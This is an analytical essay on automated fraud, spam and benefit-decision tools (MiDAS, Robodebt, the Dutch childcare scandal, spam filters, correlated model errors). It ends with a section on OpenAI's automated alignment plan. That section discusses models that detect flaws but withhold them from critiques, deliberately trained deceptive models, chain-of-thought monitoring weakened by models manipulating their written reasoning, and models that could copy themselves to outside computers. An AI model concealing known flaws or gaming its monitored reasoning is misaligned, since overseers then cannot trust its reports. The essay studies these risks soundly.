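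Even a good detector can have a precision near 7 percent when its target is rare, as in the earlier example of a million messages. That can be tolerable if someone checks every flag before acting on it. Nobody did that in these cases, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

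In roughly 28,000 other cases, the computer had flagged the claimant and staff had also played some part in the decision. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement may have halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases could have differed to begin with. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. An average doesn't show whether someone earned the money before or after losing a job, so an employee who accepted it would have repeated the computer's mistake.

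Michigan paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, seven years after the automatic decisions stopped, and chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million. By then the agency had also made the opposite mistake, removing fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic. Auditors later found that it had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. Some of the recipients were in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

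### The arithmetic of Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments shrink as they earn more. The department compared these reports with tax office records, which it commonly used as annual totals. The software divided each total evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any gap between the average and the person's reports as a sign of overpayment.

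Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, or A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging the A$13,000 over the whole year gives A$500 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in all.

To turn this into a debt, suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) The department would demand A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600, from someone who owes nothing. A second person has the same yearly earnings and also claims benefits for 13 fortnights, but earns the whole A$13,000 during those fortnights and hides it:

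| | Worked, then claimed | Worked while claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings for the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
| True earnings per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Amount truly owed | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Amount demanded | A$2,600 | A$2,600 |

Under averaging, both people get the same bill, and the one who cheated keeps more than half of the overpayment. Their yearly totals and benefit records are identical, so even a better algorithm could not have told them apart from these data, and somebody had to look at their payslips.

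Averaging works only for people who earn about the same all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the many recipients without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the Australian tax year don't coincide.

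According to *Accountability and justice*, the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. *Accountability and justice* called for a Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry. A later statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

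There is no figure for Robodebt comparable with Michigan's 93 percent error rate. In 2019 the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, which undermined every debt that rested only on averaging, including any that were correct. Some of the people accused had probably received too much, but averaging could not show who or how much.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. The scheme also lost A$565 million. The Royal Commission found that it had saved A$406 million, rather than the promised A$4.7 billion, and had cost A$971 million, according to AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

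In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. It also reports that some of those affected went without food and some died by suicide. In September parliament exempted the new payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the exemption, the compensation could have reduced victims' benefits.

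### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A Dutch parent could lose a whole year's childcare allowance over a missing signature. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, found that the tax authority administering the allowance had chosen this "all or nothing" rule itself and that the law did not explicitly require it. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised that the authority could reduce an allowance instead of cancelling it and should judge each case on its merits. But he also thought a legal argument could be made for the strict rule, and the authority adopted it.

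Suppose a parent received €10,000 towards childcare but failed to pay €500 of the contribution parents had to make themselves. The Dutch rule reclaimed all €10,000, which the parent had already spent on childcare, whereas a proportionate rule might have reclaimed €500. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each in this example. The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest debts.

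A model trained on correct and incorrect past applications used several dozen indicators to help select new applications for manual examination. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the Dutch data protection regulator later found this use of nationality discriminatory. In return for €25 million a year for extra monitoring of benefits, the authority made a modest promise to recover that sum every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly.

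Many parents came under suspicion through investigations that did not use the model. A special team investigated childcare organisations, and the tax authority could then stop the allowances of all their clients. Officials assumed, without data, that 80 percent of the clients were "bad" and 20 percent "good". In the best-known case, CAF 11, the investigation began with tips from a municipal health service. In April 2014 the authority decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents, more than a month before investigators inspected the childminding agency's records. The authorities then concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the agency.

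The government at first expected several thousand victims. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753, according to its answers to questions from the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Nearly 70,000 parents had received a full assessment, and well over half of them had their complaint upheld. Parents who felt wronged were more likely to apply, so this share is not an error rate for the original checks.

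Even the number of real victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had believed parents who said that nobody wrote to them before their allowance stopped, but the tax authority's records showed that it had sent letters to many of them. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible for the compensation, rejected the claim, arguing that the records prove only that a standard letter went out and that parents could also have been victims for other reasons (Dutch Ministry of Finance, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). She refused to reopen the cases, so nobody can settle the number. If NRC is right, there were still about 24,000 victims, several times the original estimate.

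Repair had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, as much as the monitoring programme was supposed to recover in 276 years. The Dutch government has budgeted up to €11.6 billion. According to its October 2026 letter, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, it aims to make an offer by the end of 2027 to every parent entitled to further damages, but told parliament in September 2026 that this target was under pressure.

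### Why the errors lasted for years

Most of the accused had to prove their innocence, often without knowing what they had supposedly done wrong. At times, Robodebt letters carried no contact number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. They also didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. Recipients had to submit payslips and bank statements online, and the benefits agency, Centrelink, sometimes refused to review a debt without them. A casual worker might have needed payslips, some of them years old, from several employers. Dutch parents also had to produce many documents, and the officials who handled their objections were not independent of those who had made the original decision. Michigan's auditor told the state's agency in 2016 to explain its accusations better.

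The people who could have corrected the mistakes often deferred to an earlier decision. Michigan employees let many false findings through. In the Netherlands, the tax authority chose the stricter of two readings of the law, and the courts accepted it. Officials then told ministers that the courts had left them no other legal option. One minister, Frans Weekers, initially wanted parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions, but he gave way after a court upheld the strict reading. The highest administrative court did not abandon that reading until October 2019.

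Australian tribunals ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued, and deference doesn't fully explain why. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote in the preface to her report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she had found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also described how far public servants would go to please ministers "on a quest for savings".

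An agency that judges itself by the money it demands has little reason to look for false debts. In the worked example, the A$2,600 bill to the honest worker looks like a saving until somebody overturns it. The Dutch tax authority even moved staff away from correcting mistakes to meet its target. Late in 2018 it gave monitoring work to people who should have been handling parents' objections, and a new director then had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

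Accusing people in bulk is also much quicker than repairing the damage one case at a time. By the end of 2025, Dutch courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and the office had missed the deadline 14,083 times. Some of the delay came from trying to be fair, since the office had to hear each parent's story and calculate losses that no database recorded.

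### How much was the software's fault?

Software caused the most harm in Michigan, where it both flagged people for fraud and determined that they had committed it. But people chose to automate both steps, and the reversals of cases that staff had worked on suggest that poor data and procedures would have caused many errors anyway.

Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, but the method was at fault. A clerk who averaged incomes the same way would have reached the same wrong answer. Automation made the mistake much more damaging because it removed clerks who might have asked for a payslip and made it easy to repeat the calculation hundreds of thousands of times. The government was also responsible for continuing after it had good reason to doubt that the scheme was legal.

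In the Dutch case, law and policy caused most of the harm. Even with a perfectly fair and accurate model, the authority would have found parents with missing signatures and taken their whole allowance under the strict rule. If the rule had been proportionate, the biased model would still have subjected some people to unfair checks, but a €500 mistake would have led to a debt of about €500. The parliamentary inquiry did not establish how many victims the model selected, because parliament left risk profiles and nationality out of its remit. In CAF 11, the authority also accused hundreds of people on the basis of a tip and an assumption.

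Removing the risk model would not have given Dutch benefits officials the discretion they needed, because the law did not let them make exceptions in cases of hardship. In 2004 the cabinet rejected a clause that would have allowed such exceptions, reasoning in effect that a service handling so many payments could not take individual circumstances into account. Parliament considered adding a similar clause but dropped the idea.

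### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with a system called Smart Check, which helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a model whose workings people could inspect, and consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city adjusted the model to reduce the bias.

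Amsterdam then tried the system on real applications. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, says the model was still biased. The report is part of a joint investigation with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review, which published *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025). The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which republished the investigation, also describes the system as ineffective. Developers can balance a model's errors between groups only on the data they have, which was probably one difficulty. If new applicants differ from past ones, or investigators treat them differently, the balance can disappear.

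Amsterdam had followed the standard advice on responsible AI, but a pilot on live applications still revealed problems that earlier tests had missed. The city abandoned Smart Check, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* gives the system's end date as September 2023. One city's experience with one model doesn't prove that a fair and useful system is impossible. A mistaken flag could still have put an honest applicant through an investigation, but Smart Check could not declare anyone a fraudster or send them a bill.

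## Why did the problems persist when the tools worked?

MiDAS and Robodebt failed at their basic task. Spam filters, fraud scores and, less clearly, hate speech detectors did much of what their makers intended, yet spam, fraud and abuse persist. This is partly because the harm that reaches people depends on how much spam, fraud and abuse others attempt as well as on the share the tool misses, and introducing a better tool can change both.

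### Volume and miss rate

Let V be the number of harmful items that people send and m the share that the tool misses. If every item does equal harm, the harm delivered is H = V × m.

| | Sent | Miss rate | Delivered | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Better filter, same volume | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Better filter, 5 times the volume | 5,000,000 | 1% | 50,000 | 4,950,000 |
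| Better filter, 20 times the volume | 20,000,000 | 1% | 200,000 | 19,800,000 |

Cutting the miss rate from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces the harm tenfold if nothing else changes. If volume also rises fivefold, the harm only halves, and if volume rises twentyfold, the harm doubles.

Growth on this scale is realistic. When spam rose from 58 percent of email in late 2003 to about 95 percent in early 2009, the number of spam messages per legitimate message went from 1.4 to between 15 and 20. Filters had to cut the share of spam they missed by more than 90 percent to keep the proportion of spam in inboxes the same.

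Spam costs money even when a filter blocks it. By 2012, mail servers needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam, according to Rao and Reiley. A more accurate filter does little to reduce the cost of that extra capacity.

### How senders respond to a filter

Spam volume grows when sending gets cheaper, as it did when spammers began using other people's infected computers. Better filters may also increase volume. A spammer who needs a fixed number of messages to arrive must send ten times as many when the share that filters miss falls from 10 to 1 percent. If every spammer did this, the better filters would not reduce the harm.

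*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a less obvious incentive. Spammers compete for email readers' limited attention, as fishing boats compete for the same fish. Each spammer keeps the profit from sending one more message, but that message makes the inbox more crowded for all of them. A filter that blocks everyone's spam clears the inbox, so the few messages that get through are more likely to get a reply. That attracts more spammers, and the article's economic models predict that better filtering increases the total amount of spam sent.

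Spam increased as the models predicted, but botnets were making it cheaper to send in the same years, so the trend doesn't show how much filters contributed to the increase. Spam's share of email was much lower by 2025, although filters had not got worse. Filters plausibly give spammers an incentive to send more, but other forces can outweigh it.

Senders also adapt, as fraudsters did when they talked cardholders into revealing one-time passcodes, and the miss rate rises again. Adapting is easier when the defender gives information away. A spammer can open an account with an email provider and see which messages land in the spam folder, whereas the provider had to pay engineers to learn how to recognise them. The same article therefore proposes that defenders reveal less and do more to mislead spammers, for example by running large numbers of fake email accounts that reply to spam and waste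 the spammer's time. But revealing less also hurts honest senders, who can't correct a mistaken block unless they know about it.

Even if senders change nothing, the messages that get past a filter are mostly the kinds it can't recognise. If a filter receives 950 crude scams and 50 subtle ones, and catches all the crude ones and 10 of the subtle ones, its recall is 96 percent. But the 40 scams it misses are all subtle, and its recall on subtle scams is only 20 percent. Overall recall is therefore almost useless for predicting how well the filter would do against the scams that people still receive. Meta had this problem with the scams that police in Singapore reported to it, most of which broke none of its written rules.

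Displacement moves harm to places where the tool catches effectively none of it. After Britain made banks refund scam victims, there was an increase in scam payments to foreign accounts, which the rule didn't cover. Displacement may not cancel the whole benefit, because the new route may be slower, riskier or less profitable for the criminal. But anyone who measures only the protected route will overestimate the benefit.

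### How operators respond

A company can use a better detector to catch more harm or to make fewer mistakes against honest customers. If it already tolerates the current level of harm, it may use the whole improvement to reduce mistakes, and then the share of harm it misses won't fall. The choice depends partly on revenue. Meta, for example, required 95 percent certainty before it banned a paying advertiser.

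The figures that operators report can also improve without any reduction in harm. In the table above, a company that counted blocked messages would report its best result, 19.8 million, in the row where its users received the most spam. Managers who reward staff for a number encourage them to find the easiest way to raise it. Facebook's proactive rate, for instance, went up when the company handled fewer user complaints. Sampling what users see is a better method, but it requires people who can label the sample correctly.

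Automation tends to leave fewer people who can do the work by hand, and those who remain may get less practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), long before content moderation existed. Designers who consider human operators unreliable, she wrote, still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation because something is already wrong, but skills fade without use. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would lack that experience.

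Monitoring an automated system is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task" if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, since a human then can't reliably tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong.

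She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Spam filters can likewise keep the amount of spam in inboxes steady while the amount sent multiplies, so users notice the growth only if the filter fails.

Meta certainly has fewer moderators, and some groups have reportedly shrunk by half or more. There is less evidence for a loss of skill, and the best comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. When working without AI, these doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent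 in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference well within chance. However, the AI had not improved their results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much. Doctors in both studies kept performing the examinations themselves, whereas a moderator may stop seeing whole categories of posts. Deskilling is therefore a reasonable concern, but nobody has shown that it always happens.

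Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. A company that moderates content could similarly give reviewers a random sample of posts without telling them what the software had decided. The reviewers would stay in practice, and the company would get an independent estimate of what its software misses.

### Why a second filter helps less than expected

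An obvious remedy for a leaky filter is to add another. If one misses 10 percent of harmful items and the other 5 percent, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect only 0.5 percent to get past both. This is correct only if the filters fail independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim, and it applies equally to two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

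share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the worst case, the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing and 5 percent gets through. Gorbett and colleagues compared the written answers of pairs of language models and found a correlation of about 0.25. If the two filters' errors were that correlated, 2.1 percent of harmful items would get past both, about four times the share given by simple multiplication.

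Developers can make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 separate programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide when to launch an anti-missile interceptor. In 1984 they ran each program on a million test cases. All 27 were right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed, but on some test cases eight programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the chance of even one such case in the whole experiment would have been only about one in 5,000, even with a 1 percent failure rate for every program. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

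Language models share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote often chose a wrong answer that many models shared.

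Choosing better or more varied models doesn't reliably solve this. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that mistakes were also more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. But when Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the share of false claims that both accepted hardly changed. It fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the models' internal states and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

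Filters that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. A well-written message from a known spam server can get past a filter that checks the text, but not a blocklist. This advantage shrinks once attackers know about both filters, because they will look for messages that pass both. The filters may then start to miss the same spam, even if their errors were independent a year earlier.

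It is also hard to confirm that two filters are independent. If each misses one harmful item in 1,000 and they are independent, both will miss the same item about once in a million. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low would require running about three million known harmful items through both filters without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

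Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error, because the statements contradict each other. But if both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

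A second filter also adds false alarms if items are blocked whenever either filter flags them. Two independent filters that each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless items will together flag almost 2 percent.

### Weinberg's technological fix

People hoped to solve social problems with engineering long before email. According to Johnston (2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. Weinberg (1966, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*) argued that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to change their behaviour. A new technology may need far fewer decisions. For example, a woman has to remember a contraceptive pill every day but chooses an intrauterine device only once. Car makers can build safer cars more quickly than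 anyone can teach the public to drive carefully, and a desalination plant can supply a dry region without anyone having to use less water.

In most of Weinberg's examples, unlike in spam and fraud, nobody is trying to defeat the technology. People who waste water, for example, aren't trying to get around the desalination plant. His main example with an opponent was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought might be the nearest thing to a technological fix for war because it made attacking so dangerous. He also called the resulting peace perhaps the best example of how unstable such fixes can be.

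Weinberg was more cautious than the phrase "technological fix" suggests. He wrote that such fixes "tend to be incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something upsets them. He also wrote that they often replace one social problem with another. He agreed with his critics that technology would never replace social change, but thought it could buy time for it. Spam filters similarly bought time by keeping email usable for the twenty years it took large providers to require bulk senders to authenticate their mail.

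### Three rules for technological fixes

Weinberg's examples don't tell us in advance which problems technology can fix. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, recommends three rules that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published in Nature in 2008. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution.
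2. People must be able to judge its effects by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to help decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrasted vaccines with methods for teaching children to read. A vaccine does nearly everything needed to prevent a disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Its benefits are hard to dispute, and researchers have had more than two centuries to improve the same basic technique. No method of teaching reading has a comparable record. *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly compares vaccines with face masks, whose benefit depends on the material, the fit, the distance between people and much else.

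The earlier cases compare with the rules as follows:

| Tool | Cause and effect | Clear test of success | Standard core to improve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips against counterfeit cards | Yes: copied data no longer makes a working card | Yes | Yes | Losses fell 87% from 2016 to 2025 |
| Matching known abuse images | Yes for copies, no for new images | Yes for copies | Yes | The tool works; its effect on abuse is unknown |
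| Spam filters | Yes for the inbox, no for the spammer's motive | Mostly, though lost mail is hard to count | Yes | Inboxes stayed usable; spam continued |
| Card fraud scoring | Partly: it estimates the chance of theft | Mostly, since victims complain | Yes | Losses fell relative to spending |
| Hate speech detection | No: meaning depends on context | No: reviewers disagree | Only partly | Prevalence fell, but most hateful posts probably stayed up |
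| Robodebt | No: yearly income can't show fortnightly income | No: the agency counted its demands as savings | Yes, but a faulty one | The tool failed |

The rules fit the six cases fairly well. Chips, which satisfy all three rules, produced the clearest fall in harm, and hate speech detection, which satisfies none of them fully, has the most disputed record. But six cases is a small sample, and rules like these are easy to apply once the results are known. Robodebt also shows that the third rule helps little without the first, since a standard method with a faulty premise repeats the same error everywhere.

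In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without an established body of theory or a standard technique to improve. The paper treats the rules as a way to screen out unpromising technologies. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule makes its total zero.

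Spam filters show why such a veto could mislead. A filter acts directly on the cause if the problem is unwanted mail in someone's inbox, but it barely touches the cause if the problem is that spam is profitable, and an expert might then give it a zero. The filters were still worth having because they reduced the harm, but failing the first rule meant that spammers kept trying and someone had to keep updating the filters.

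The two clearest technical successes, chips and image-matching, don't require anyone to guess what a person intended, and outsiders can test whether they work. They are also hard to evade, because a criminal needs a working copy of the chip or a recognisable copy of the picture. As Weinberg advised, neither depends on millions of people making a careful decision every day. They have these advantages because they took on narrow problems, which left online card fraud and new images to other methods.

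### Is a lasting problem a failure?

A defender of these tools could object that the question is unfair. Nobody calls vaccines a failure because diseases still exist, and billions of people can use email even though spam persists. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* was critical of filters, but accepted that Gates had been right if the standard was a tolerable inbox. Most users have little idea how much spam filters block, because providers discard the great majority of it before it reaches even the junk folder. Rao and Reiley report that email traffic worldwide fell by a third when one large spammer was shut down in 2009.

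This is a strong objection, though the benefit of a filter is smaller than the share of spam it blocks. The better filter in the earlier table blocks 99 percent of five million messages, but spammers might have sent fewer without it. Suppose that better filtering caused the whole fivefold rise in volume, and that every tenfold change in the miss rate changes volume by the same factor. Removing the old filter would then raise the miss rate from 10 to 100 percent and cut the volume from 1,000,000 messages to 200,000, all of which would arrive. People receive 50,000 with the better filter, so it spares them 75 percent of the spam they would otherwise get. If filters caused only some of the growth, the true figure is between 75 and 99 percent, so the benefit is large in either case.

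So the objection is right about the second level of success, and the fact that spammers are still in business doesn't show that spam filters failed. But the claim that things would have been worse without the tool needs evidence in each case, because it is compatible with any result. It is also no defense of Robodebt, which didn't reach the first level.

It also doesn't show that a problem is closed. Gates promised that spam would be solved, but mail providers still need anti-spam teams. Counterfeit cards come closer to the third level, because the remaining losses should shrink as magnetic-stripe readers disappear, even if fraud detection doesn't improve.

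## What has been promised for automated alignment research?

Chips in bank cards had a narrow job and a clear test of success. AI developers have taken on a much broader job, using AI systems to work out how to make more capable AI systems do what people intend. Some of their promises are about alignment research, and others are about AI research in general. Keeping the general promises wouldn't necessarily keep the ones about alignment, because a system that speeds up all AI research could make AI more capable without making it easier to control.

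### The plan

In 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike meant an AI system aligned well enough to help people align more capable ones. That August, in *Our approach to alignment research*, OpenAI adopted the goal of building a system that could help solve "all other alignment problems".

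The plan has three steps:

1. Build a model about as good as human experts at alignment research.
2. Check whether people can trust it to do that research honestly.
3. Have it work out how to align its successor, which then does the same for the next model, until one of them can align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human.

Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he expected AI to take over alignment research one type of task at a time. Some tasks, such as running experiments, are ordinary machine-learning work that the industry would automate anyway. Others are specific to alignment, such as choosing experiments that would show how to supervise a stronger model, and his team would have to automate those itself. He wanted AI to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, because the work people still do limits total output. If people still do 10 percent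 of the work, output can rise at most tenfold, however fast the AI is, and if they do 1 percent, the limit is a hundredfold.

Leike gave several reasons why this should be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. People can understand the work of a system about as capable as they are. Judging research is easier than doing it, since a reader can recognise a good paper without being able to write one. The system doesn't need long-term goals, because people can give it short, separate tasks. And it doesn't have to compete with other companies' products, so its developers can accept safety measures that make it less capable.

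Filan objected that a model creative enough to do this research, and expert in how AI systems deceive people, might already be dangerous. In that case people would have to solve much of the problem before they got any help with it. OpenAI had acknowledged this possibility in 2022. Leike replied that nobody knew in which order models would acquire these skills, but that developers could measure them separately, comparing how much a model helps with alignment research against how well it can break security and copy itself to outside computers. The plan therefore depends on models becoming useful for alignment research before they become dangerous.

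The same model could also speed up the work of making AI more capable. Leike thought alignment would still gain more, because it had far fewer researchers. That depends largely on how companies divide the AI labour, and so on how much computing power they give to alignment. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If each group gets the equivalent of 10,000 extra researchers, alignment research grows 101-fold and capabilities research only 11-fold. But if AI makes everyone ten times as productive, both grow tenfold, and capabilities research stays ten times as large as alignment research.

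### Checking whether the model is honest

Leike's team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate work too difficult to judge unaided, an approach called scalable oversight. This helps only if the assistant reports the problems it can detect. To test this, researchers plant a subtle flaw in, for example, a computer program. They train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and ask another copy to write a critique. Suppose the first copy detects 90 percent of the flaws, but the critiques mention only 60 percent. The model then apparently detects many flaws it doesn't report, which is a good reason not to rely on its reviews. A small gap between the two figures is more reassuring, though mainly about flaws like the planted ones.

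The team also planned to train some models to deceive people and test whether its methods caught them. To keep this safe, a model might have a harmless secret goal, such as getting someone to say a catchphrase.

Leike was less worried about an obviously misaligned model than about one that was "probably fine". He imagined a system that could earn a billion dollars a week while a few experts kept asking for more time because their tests were inconclusive. Better measurement would help, but he also wanted independent auditors because his own team had an incentive to believe its work had succeeded.

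OpenAI mainly checked its models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, known as the chain of thought. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports in *An Alien Mind* that this check is becoming less reliable, because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down and are getting better at manipulating what they do write. The second step of the plan may therefore be getting harder as the first gets easier.

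### Four years and a fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years and dedicated 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then to the effort. Leike told Filan that the team should have a good idea of which techniques would work by mid-2025, have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026, and have solved the whole problem by mid-2027.

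OpenAI warned in the announcement that the team was "not guaranteed to succeed" and said that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. It didn't say how many researchers it had to convince or who would ask them, and Leike told Filan that experts disagreed even about which lines of research were promising.

Leike's mid-2026 date was conditional on someone having built sufficiently capable models by then. If no one had, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. The condition is sensible, but it makes a missed date hard to interpret, because defenders of the forecast can blame a lack of capable models instead of the alignment methods. Leike did say that if capable models arrived and his team still missed its goal, it would have to tell the public.

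Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

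Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received close to the promised 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or a small amount at first and most of it in the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

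Because the pledge had no schedule, nobody could prove in 2024 that OpenAI had broken it. The company had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to a particular team, so other teams could have used some of it. But it is hard to see how refusing the main team's requests fits the promise. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that fifth would be little more than 1 percent of the total by mid-2027.

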